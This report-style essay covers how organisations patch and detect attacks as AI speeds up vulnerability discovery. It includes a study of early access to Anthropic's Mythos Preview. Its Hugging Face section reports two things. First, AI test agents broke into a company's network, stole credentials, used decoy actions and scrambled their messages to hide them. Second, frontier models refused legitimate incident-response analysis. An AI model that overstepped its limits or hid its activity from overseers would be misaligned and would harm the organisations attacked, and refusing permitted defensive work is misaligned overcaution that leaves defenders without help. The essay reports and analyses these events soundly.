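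**Keeping fixes private until they ship.** Hiding a fix until release day would remove the clue that Epoch AI's model used. Ament and colleagues suggest this, along with moving fixes from test versions to the public release sooner. In an open-source project, secrecy means fewer people can review the fix, and PHP's experience shows how easily a secret leaks once dozens of people have to know it. Secrecy also ends at release, so it doesn't help users who install the fix late. PaperCut's attacker started by comparing the software before and after the patch, and Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can use this method to find the repaired flaw in Windows without seeing the source code.

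**Updating automatically** removes most of the bank's 30 days. cPanel, whose software manages web servers for hosting companies, released a fix for a login flaw on 28 April 2026, about 28 hours after confirming the report. cPanel later wrote in *CVE-2026-41940* that, by its own count, more than 98% of its servers worldwide were running an updated version. That is far better than the 26% in Verizon's data, but cPanel doesn't specify how many days it took, and it supplies a single product that can update itself.

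Automatic updates have become close to essential for small websites. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, the most common software for building websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let strangers take over a site. Attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Administrators who test an update and then wait for a maintenance window cannot install it that quickly. WordPress sites install security releases automatically unless the owner has turned this off, but Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) still urged owners to check that the patch had been installed.

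When a vendor sends an update to every machine at once, a mistake spreads as fast as a fix would, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update. Releasing updates in stages over a few hours seems a fair compromise for most software. It suits hospital pumps or a refinery less well, because the first few failures there could hurt someone.

A web application firewall can protect an unpatched website by inspecting each request before it arrives and blocking those that look like a known attack. Security companies call a filter for one specific flaw a virtual patch. CrowdSec built one for the PHP flaw from the leaked details and switched it on at 10:13 UTC on 21 October, 3 hours 47 minutes before the official fix. It blocked its first request 24 minutes later. Wordfence released firewall protection on the day of the WordPress patch, and Cloudflare's filter stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target.

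These are the shortest delays in this chain, and an organisation doesn't have to restart or test its own software to use the filter. But the filter's quality depends on how well its author understands the attack. Someone who finds a different route to the same flaw may get past it, and a strict filter can block honest users. Blocking all form uploads, for example, makes sense for a site that takes none, but would stop customers of a photo-printing site from sending their pictures. CrowdSec advises its customers to keep the filter on only until they have upgraded the last server. A busy team may see the blocked attacks, feel safe and never get to the upgrade.

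### Official deadlines

Regulators can set deadlines for installing patches, and CISA's are the most specific. When CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, it sets a deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with it. On 20 April 2026, for example, it added a PaperCut flaw from 2023 with a deadline of 4 May, according to Patch Day Alert's *PaperCut's other bug just became a ransomware vector again*. Criminals were using the flaw to spread ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. A two-week limit is strict compared with Verizon's 43-day median, but it would still have been ten days too long for the PaperCut flaws of August.

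Bank supervisors have taken a looser approach. The European Central Bank gave banks until 31 October 2026 to hand in plans. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expects banks to patch promptly and to track their progress against defined timelines, but its technology guideline doesn't require them all to patch within the same number of days. This flexibility makes sense because a bank's cash machines, phone app and forty-year-old ledger can't all follow the same schedule, and a rushed change to the ledger could stop payments across a country.

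Public evidence on whether organisations meet these deadlines is poor. Verizon's 26% comes closest, since it concerns the flaws on CISA's list, but it isn't a compliance rate, because CISA's deadlines bind federal civilian agencies and nearly all of the 13,000 organisations in the data are free to ignore them. Measuring compliance would require the share of the agencies' affected machines that were fixed by each due date. The European deadline is even harder to judge from outside, because a bank can submit an excellent plan on time and still patch as slowly as before, and supervisors generally keep what they learn about individual banks confidential.

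### Organisations that can't keep up

Deadlines and faster releases help organisations that have somebody to act on them. Murphy and Stone call organisations without such staff "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and are slow to install patches. In the same UK survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

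Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect used to be a fairly reasonable gamble. An attack took skilled people many hours, there were far more weak targets than skilled attackers, and a small firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone. AI reduces the effort each additional attack takes, so more targets become worth attacking. It also lets attackers exploit a new flaw sooner, so a trailing firm that caught up with today's best practice might still be too slow.

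The PaperCut campaign came after the paper and fits its argument well. One attacker hit hundreds of organisations in two days, apparently without caring who they were. Schools and other educational bodies had 204 of the 440 servers, and libraries, charities and churches were among the rest. GreyNoise thinks there were so many schools because they are PaperCut's main customers. This also supports the argument, because nobody singled the schools out and being a dull target didn't protect them. The campaign is weaker evidence on the amount of harm, since the attacker took over entire networks at only 12 victims and GreyNoise found that ordinary precautions still made a difference.

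Some systems can't receive a fix because software makers stop supporting old versions after a few years. Arakas (2026) examined six widely used products that run on more than 44 million internet-facing servers and found that at least 6 million of those servers, or about one in seven, had a version that no longer gets security updates. In October, PHP's maintainers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists 8.1 and everything older as receiving no official release. Owners of servers running those older versions have to upgrade, which may mean rewriting parts of a website whose author left years ago.

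For a small organisation, the most realistic improvement is probably to outsource patching. A school that pays a company to host its website and printing system no longer has to watch for advisories about them and act within days. The host can patch thousands of customers' systems at once, and cPanel's figures suggest that this can happen quickly. The school then depends on the host's choices, including its mistakes, and pays a monthly fee for services it used to run on its own computer. Factories and hospitals can outsource less, because much of their vulnerable equipment has to stay on site.

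## Putting AI into detection and incident response

An organisation that can't install a fix in time can still limit the damage by noticing the attack and shutting the attacker out. This is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches computers and networks for signs of intrusion. SOC analysts can't investigate every alert properly. Those at large centres process tens of thousands a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and only a negligible fraction turn out to be real break-ins.

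A language model can read a security alert, look up related records and explain what probably happened. This often doesn't require a restricted model. Anthropic, for example, tells customers they can triage alerts with its generally available models. Much of the delay therefore occurs inside the organisation after it has access to a model.

### Giving a model authority in stages

A careful team might proceed as follows:

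| Step | What the team must show before going further | What commonly stalls it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the logs | The model can find the records an analyst would use, and no others | Scattered data, privacy rules, internal approval |
| Test on past incidents | Its verdicts match what really happened | Few incidents with a reliable record |
| Run it beside analysts, with no power to act | It copes with live alerts, and analysts can check its reasoning | Analysts have to compare verdicts on top of their normal work |
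| Measure missed attacks and false alarms | Both stay below limits that the team set in advance | Too few real attacks to count |
| Allow limited actions | Mistakes are rare, and staff can quickly reverse them | Liability for a wrong automatic action |

### Connecting the logs

When the bank's analyst sees a suspicious login, she may check where the employee is travelling, which programs ran on the laptop and what the payment system recorded. The model needs the same information, which may belong to three departments. Many SOCs gather logs in a searchable store called a SIEM (security information and event management system), but some records usually stay elsewhere.

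Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One engineer described customers whose security products "don't play well together" or had never been put into use. About half blamed language models' unreliable answers on missing context, and some doubted that most SOCs were ready to supply it. All 25 had already used language models and had volunteered to discuss them, so SOCs in general may be even less prepared.

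Logs also show what employees and customers do, and they sometimes contain passwords. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral researchers spent six months inside a multinational company's SOC, building AI tools with its analysts. Confidentiality rules required them to run the model on the company's own infrastructure, and they could get only part of one graphics processor, so they chose a small open-weight model. Early access to a frontier model would have made little difference to these tools, because the company's rules did not let outside models process the data.

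A lack of internal approval held up another of their tools, which looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system. The tool would save analysts little work unless it could query other company systems automatically, which the researchers' original proposal to the company's AI governance team didn't cover. They paused development and discussed safeguards with the team, but didn't get approval. Analysts kept using the tool by feeding it data manually.

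### Testing on past incidents

The next step requires labelled incidents, meaning old alerts with a record of whether the attack was real and how it unfolded. These can be hard to find. The company that Hahn and colleagues studied rarely wrote formal reports on the causes of an incident unless it was severe.

Even simple examples for an AI tool to learn from took time to collect. The researchers built a tool that turned plain-English requests into SIEM searches, but its first version disrupted analysts' work because it had learned mostly from the security vendor's website. It needed examples from real investigations, which busy analysts were slow to supply, so the SOC's director eventually told them to contribute. Analysts used the tool more after that.

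Public tests can fill some of the gap. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on a set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, and a set of 35, five of them real attacks. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and did well on the real attacks. The test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* is closer to an analyst's job, because the model starts with one alert and has to find the evidence itself by searching a live SIEM. A good score on either test justifies a trial on the bank's own alerts, where attacks are far rarer.

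### Why validation on live data takes time

Suppose the bank records 100,000 events a day, and one of them belongs to a real attack. A detection tool catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it flags about 100 harmless events and almost always the attack too, so an analyst who opens one of these alerts has roughly a 1% chance of finding an attack.

In a test with 50 attacks and 50 harmless events, the same tool would probably catch 49 or 50 of the attacks and flag none of the harmless events, so every alarm would be correct. The results differ because attacks are 50,000 times as common in the test as at the bank.

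A test of that size can't measure the false-alarm rate accurately enough either. If a tool flags none of 50 harmless events, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the bank would get about 6,000 false alarms a day.

Defenders can answer this question fairly quickly with live data, because each day adds another 100,000 events. The trial should still run for at least a month, because salary payments and software updates can make normal activity look strange.

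Counting missed attacks takes much longer. To be 95% confident that a tool catches at least 90% of attacks, the bank would need to see it catch about 29 in a row. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99%, the bank would need to see about 300 in a row. That would take ten months at one attack a day, and almost six years at a company that confirms one attack a week. A missed attack may also leave no alert, in which case the team learns about it only if another tool or a later investigation finds it.

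Teams can speed this up by staging attacks on their own systems. The bank's testers could carry out 30 in a week and would know what the tool should have caught. But these tests cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and a real attacker may try something else.

A second model could sort the first tool's alerts, but it might dismiss real ones. If it closes 90% of the false alarms, analysts have about ten left each day instead of 100. If it also closes 5% of the real alerts by mistake, the two tools together miss about 6% of attacks instead of 1%. False alarms have long been the main burden of SOC work, but Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners become more concerned about unnoticed attacks as they delegate more to language models.

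### Letting the model act

Practitioners in the same study disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst considered them too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because if the system locks an account by mistake, "the admin can unlock it the next day."

Both can be right, depending on the action. Locking one employee's account overnight does little harm, but disconnecting the bank's payment servers at the end of the month could delay thousands of salaries. The bank could let the model lock ordinary accounts but require a person's approval for anything that affects payments.

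The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company had used a language model to automate parts of its incident response, including the narrow task of handling "impossible traveler" alerts. These occur when the same account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

Liability is harder to settle when the SOC belongs to an outside company. If its model shuts down a customer's online shop by mistake, the contract has to determine who pays for the lost sales. One engineer at such a company feared that errors would harm its reputation and drive customers away.

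Many SOCs therefore begin with writing tasks. Most of the practitioners valued language models for summaries and incident reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. One SOC was still testing AI-written report text when interviewed, and later told the researchers that the tool had gone into regular use. Reports are a safer place to start because a person can correct a bad one before it reaches a customer, but using AI to write them does little to stop an attack.

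### How long deployments have taken

Independent figures for the time from purchase to live use are scarce. The closest comes from Hahn and colleagues, who report that two researchers built three tools and a shared platform in six months. The researchers spent most of the first month learning how the security team worked. By the end, analysts were using the tools, although one tool still lacked the automation it needed. An ordinary company might take longer if it had no such researchers to build the tools, or less time if it bought a finished product and was willing to send its data to the vendor.

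Access doesn't guarantee regular use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a 2025 field study of 45 analysts at one organisation who had GPT-4 for ten months. They made 3,090 queries, about seven per analyst per month, and only some kept using it. The most common request, at 31%, was for help understanding a command. That can save an analyst several minutes, but it is a much more limited use than having a model monitor the network.

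The AI companies' own evidence is more favourable and less detailed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case shows that a defender got some practical use from the model within about three months of the earliest access, but Anthropic didn't say how long the bank took to set it up or how many false alarms it raised.

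Microsoft has reported faster triage and repair among users of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams. Hahn and colleagues point out that such overall figures don't explain how the tool changes an individual analyst's decisions. The figures also don't show how long it takes a customer to achieve these gains.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face already had AI in its detection system when OpenAI's test agents broke into its network in July 2026. It also had access to frontier models but couldn't use them for much of the investigation. Times are in UTC.

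- 9 July, 02:28: the agents take their first recorded action, outside Hugging Face's network.
- 11 and 12 July: over the weekend, the agents carry out about two-thirds of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions.
- 13 July, 14:14: the last action takes place, after Hugging Face's security team has cut off network access.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and describes how hosted models blocked its analysis.
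- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) reveals that its own models were responsible and says it has admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.
- 27 July: Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction.

The exact times come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The weekend share comes from daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

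Hugging Face credits AI with discovering the attack. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals eventually exposed the intrusion. But several tools had produced warnings earlier, as noze reports, and the system had not connected them or raised their priority soon enough. The agents stayed active for four and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

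The security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done, which passwords and access keys they had stolen, and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services. The material included real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't tell a responder from an attacker.

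Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

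The analysis mattered for containing the breach as well as documenting it. The agents had compressed and scrambled their messages, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them. A company that stopped there might not have changed most of the stolen passwords and keys. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scrambling method and decode the messages.

It is less clear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to them, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test they were trying to pass. Hugging Face could also switch models more easily than most organisations, because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital with the same logs might have needed days just to find suitable hardware and someone to set it up.

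### Why safeguards block defenders

Defensive and offensive requests can contain the same text. A responder who asks what a malicious program does has to show the program to the model, and an attacker who wants to improve it would do the same. If a model accepted requests from anyone who claimed to be handling an emergency, attackers would make that claim too.

Safeguards can also block much milder questions. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes how, in April, Claude Code refused to help a user look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for managing code. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

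David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, drew the broad conclusion from the Hugging Face case that there is "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that open models let responders work "without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on open models, but his complaint about models refusing requests during an emergency is reasonable.

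Sacks's argument is strongest for reading logs, which an open-weight model did well enough, and weaker for other tasks. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model can be an adequate substitute for one security task and not for another. GLM-5.2 reconstructed an attack successfully, but that doesn't show that it could match a frontier model at planning one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

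### Emergency access and fallback models

OpenAI had already reduced refusals for verified defenders who used GPT-5.5 to analyse malware. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, therefore overstated the problem when she said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards. But a company had to join OpenAI's programme first, and the safeguards still blocked activities such as credential theft. Hugging Face's logs were full of such activities, so even a verified team might have met some refusals.

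Providers have since made it clearer how defenders can get access for this work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Anthropic's Defense Access also covers both, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked.

Applying for access during an attack would usually be too late. The PaperCut attacker's break-ins all took place in less than two days, which is Anthropic's target for reviewing a Defense Access application. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology vendor WWT, reports that some applicants get approval within one business day. Even if that speed is typical, a company that applied on a Saturday morning would have to wait until Monday, and Hugging Face's attackers did most of their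 work over a weekend.

WWT therefore recommends that every company that defends software have at least one verified account before an incident. This is cheap and sensible, as long as somebody tests the account on realistic attack material. Providers could also offer verified companies a temporary emergency setting with fewer blocks and close monitoring. The provider would already have checked the company's identity, so it wouldn't have to assess a stranger's claims during an attack. An intruder who took over the company's account could abuse the setting, so the provider would need a second way to confirm the request, such as a call to a registered phone number.

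Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run on the company's own infrastructure. noze adds that the company should name this model in its incident plan and test it in advance. A good test would use logs from an old incident, preferably with scrambled messages, and compare the model's account with what investigators established, because an open-weight model may accept everything it receives and still misread the attack.

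The refusals also prompted more than 40 organisations to join Nvidia's new Open Secure AI Alliance and promise to build and share open security tools, Platformer reported. Shared tools could save each member some of the work of building a fallback, but members would still have to connect the tools to their own logs and pay for the hardware.

A small company probably shouldn't keep expensive processors idle for an attack that may never come. It could instead hire an incident response firm that has a verified account and a tested open-weight model. The company and the firm should agree beforehand on which logs the firm may see and which systems it may disconnect, because the company's lawyer may be hard to reach outside working hours.

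## What changed at firms that had early access

Most figures on early access come from the AI companies and their partners, and they rarely cover organisations without it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the best comparison so far. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records to follow 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

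The 13 are the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which announced in May that it had joined. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could get Mythos Preview. Many of them make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. They had AI tools too, but weaker ones. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and China's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

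### Twice as many disclosures

Mosk estimates the effect of access to Mythos Preview using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at firms with access with the change at firms without it. Comparing only the totals before and after April would mix the effect of access with everything else that changed in those months, such as a general rise in bug hunting. Suppose disclosures triple at firms with access, from 100 a month to 300, and grow by half at firms without it, from 10 to 15. Three divided by one and a half is two, so the method estimates that access doubled disclosures. The estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the programme.

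By this method, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month at a firm that used to disclose 29. Members also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, those with above-median potential damage. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also doubled, so the increase wasn't limited to memory errors, which AI finds easily because they tend to crash a program.

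The 120% describes a typical member, because the main calculation gives every firm the same weight. CrowdStrike, which rarely discloses a flaw, counts as much as Microsoft. When Mosk gives more weight to firms with more flaws, disclosures roughly triple. The monthly averages show how uneven the increase was:

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
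| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei (Chinese) | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Oracle (not in the first group) | 28 | 67 | 719 |

Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the members' total increase by the summer. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, disclosed no flaws in the period. Companies publish CVEs for products that other people use, and a bank that repairs its own payment system has no reason to publish one. The study therefore provides evidence about software makers but almost none about organisations that mainly run software.

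### When the increase came

A CVE usually appears together with a fix, so the monthly figures show roughly when work with the model reached the release stage. The estimates below are for the launch partners, relative to Chinese firms and to February, the last month before partners had the model:

- March, when partners were already using it: 43% more disclosures
- April: 27% more
- May: 68% more
- June to September: between 62% and 189% more, depending on the month

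Mosk attributes the March rise to early use, which is possible but would have been very quick. Before the members had access, half of their flaws were published more than 75 days after a CVE number was reserved. At that pace, a flaw whose number was reserved on 15 March would have been published at the end of May. Some of the March disclosures may instead have come from work with earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The larger increase from June fits better with the use of Mythos Preview, and puts most of the effect two months or more after the launch.

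The additional flaws were mostly new discoveries, or at least newly registered ones. The increase came from flaws published within three months of reservation, while the number that had waited longer barely changed. The median time from reservation to publication also fell, from 75 days before access to 22 days after it. It should have risen if members had been clearing out old reports, since those flaws had already waited a long time.

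The 22-day median does not measure how long members took to fix a flaw. A company that finds a flaw in its own product may reserve the flaw's number only when the patch is nearly ready, so the count can miss most of the work. The median also excludes slow cases that were still unpublished when the data ended.

### Who found the extra flaws

Before access, the average member published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. This is the most direct sign that members were using the model on their own code, but this rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 a month to 54, even though independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview.

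Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, since an Anthropic researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft counts as an outsider. But this can't explain all the growth in outside reports, because reports from individuals without a known employer also tripled. Most of the growth came from people who had no credited vulnerabilities in 2024. They may have been using public models, which were improving quickly.

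Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who were already active in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. For a typical researcher in this group, the decline is about one flaw every two years. If the shift is real, it helps companies that never had the model, because experienced researchers are now searching their code instead.

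### Did the extra work slow down fixes?

If a company finds twice as many flaws with the same number of engineers, each fix might take longer. Mosk tested for this bottleneck at two stages of the process.

The first test uses 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to software vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. The initiative buys flaws from outside researchers, passes them to the vendor and, once the fix is out, publishes a notice and the date of its report. These reports arrive whether or not the vendor has a new model, so fix times show whether a large number of internal discoveries delayed other work. Glasswing firms became somewhat faster at fixing these flaws compared with other vendors, although the difference could be chance. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

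A second measure from the same reports, the share of flaws fixed within 90 days, is much less reassuring. Before access, members had fixed only 28% of the flaws in that time. The estimated change is an increase of 13 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 42 points either way, so this result alone is compatible with the share falling to zero. The finding of no slowdown therefore rests on the average number of days. The 28% also shows that even some of the world's richest software companies usually took more than three months to fix a flaw that an outsider had reported.

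The other test covers 14,855 flaws tracked by Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or SUSE, which distribute versions of Linux. Their security teams had to release many more fixes without having the model themselves. The median time from the publication of a member's flaw to a fixed package stayed at one day. Before access, distributors had fixed 83% of these flaws within 90 days, and the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points. The median time is short because it is measured from publication, when the software's developer has usually finished the patch. The test therefore measures how quickly a distributor can package a fix, which is a much smaller job than writing one.

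### Why the unfixed findings don't show up

Both of Mosk's tests cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. A flaw that an engineer has known about since April but hasn't fixed has no public record, so it can't lengthen the average. This may be why the results seem to conflict with Anthropic's figures, which show reviewers and maintainers falling further behind.

Outside reports that took a long time to fix can also be missing from the data, which end in late October. A flaw reported in mid-June could enter the first test only if the vendor fixed it within about four and a half months. If Glasswing members had left their hardest cases open, they would look faster than they were. Other vendors' data have the same problem, so comparing the two groups removes the bias they share, but it can't remove bias from a change that happened only at Glasswing firms.

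Companies also have good reason to handle outside reports first, because the finder may publish after a deadline, while a flaw that a company discovers in its own code usually has no deadline. Doing so would produce the pattern the study found, with steady times for outside reports and a growing private list of flaws found internally.

The length of that list can only be guessed. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws by late May. Publishing that many would take 21 months at the 470 or so extra disclosures a month that the main estimate implies for all 13 firms together. The firms' raw totals rose by more, from about 340 a month before the launch to 1,900 a month from June to September. At that increase of about 1,560 a month, it would take a little over six months. Both calculations are rough, because the 10,000 include findings from dozens of other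 partners, and the disclosures include flaws that people found without the model. Both also leave out everything found since May. In open-source code alone, Anthropic had more than 31,000 unreviewed findings in November.

Mosk agrees that fixing may be the real limit. He also notes that the data end before installation, so the study can't show whether any user became safer.

### How much was due to early access?

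Anthropic chose large American firms with strong security teams, and these firms might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms even without early access. To check this, Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened in April 2025 and found no effect. The estimate falls only to about 100% when the calculation allows the member firms to have had their own trend since January 2024.

With so few members, one or two could drive the result. Excluding Google lowers the estimate more than excluding any other member, but the estimate is still a doubling. When Mosk estimates the effect separately for each of the 13 firms, the average increase is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 240%.

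**Chinese disclosure rules.** Since 2021, Chinese vendors have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. There is no sign that the government told them to publish less after April 2026, which would have made Glasswing firms look better by comparison. The flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the share coming through independent organisations, which don't need the vendor's permission to publish, barely changed. One of those organisations, VulDB, issued far fewer numbers for Chinese products between May and July, which may have exaggerated the gap for a while. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how many flaws it keeps out of every public database.

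Members' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, that weren't in the first Glasswing group. This rise isn't quite statistically significant by the usual test, but it is by the method that estimates each member separately. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. Ending early explains much of the difference from the main result, since the rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest in April and May.

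The headline 120% therefore depends heavily on June to September, when early access was no longer the only difference between the two groups. By then, Western firms could use GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, while Chinese firms could use neither. Data from these months is better evidence for the effect of having American frontier models at all than for the effect of getting one a few weeks before everybody else.

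In another check, Mosk added a separate effect for the period since Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. The increase attributed to Mythos Preview then fell from about 120% to about 63%. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because the February effect also covers March, when partners already had Mythos Preview. Still, the drop also suggests that partners had begun to pull ahead before they got Mythos Preview.

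Oracle wasn't in the first group, yet it went from 28 disclosures a month to 719, more than any member of that group. Anthropic didn't name the organisations that joined in June, so Oracle may have had Mythos Preview by then, or it may have used another model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Glasswing came with usage credits, so partners may also have found more flaws simply because they searched more. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview improved more clearly at building exploits and raising fewer false alarms. A company with the same budget and a public model might have found many of the same flaws, but would have spent more staff time checking them.

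The 40% from the comparison with other Western firms is probably the fairest estimate of what early access itself added in the first two months. It is also the least certain estimate, and it excludes flaws that members found in those two months but published later.

### The surge beyond Glasswing

Independent counts confirm that disclosures rose sharply. Epoch AI (2026) tracks high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major organisations, at least eight of which were Glasswing firms. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the most they had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. These counts have no comparison group, and Epoch AI warns that some of the rise may come from more people looking for bugs.

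The increase has spread far beyond these organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows about 4,000 CVEs a month from all sources in 2025, 9,756 in July 2026 and 17,001 in October. The total rose to 17,223 in November, the smallest monthly increase since May. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. November's small increase is only weak evidence that this has begun.

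It is hard to say how many of these flaws AI found. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, counted 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder. That is under 3% of the total, but people who use AI often take the credit themselves. The number of different finders credited was 2.6 times that of a year earlier, and most were credited for the first time. The many newcomers suggest that publicly available tools contributed a good deal to the surge.

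### Whether attackers used the new disclosures

Attackers can also learn from each disclosure where to look. So far, they don't seem to have made much use of the extra flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication was 1.4% before the launch, and it then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number exploited didn't change relative to large firms outside China. Mosk used that comparison for the number because public catalogues record attacks on Chinese products much later.

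The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because members disclose more flaws. Before the launch, members disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. In April and May, members disclosed about 670 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of each month's flaws, the share would drop to 1.0% without anyone being safer.

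The extra flaws added few or no attacks, although the numbers are small enough that the figures can rule out only a doubling of attacks within three months of disclosure, not a moderate rise. The study doesn't show that members found flaws just before attackers would have. If they had, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers were already using when they became public) should fall, and it hasn't. It may still fall, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch. These firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would take time to detect.

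*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar pattern across all software. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with earlier years. They had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, close to the rate for all flaws. Only one of the 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's findings was known to have been exploited.

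Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" and warns that exploitation often comes months after disclosure. But in the same data, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may be getting faster, or they may have more recent flaws to choose from.

Later counts are more worrying. Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, as Hinton reported, though CVEs rose by 105%. The gap is smaller in Google's count. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the company's threat analysts recorded 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by two-thirds, while Epoch AI's totals show CVEs rising by about 80% on the same basis. Google tracks far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, so the two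 may be tracking different kinds of attack, but Google's data also include July and August, when disclosures were much higher.

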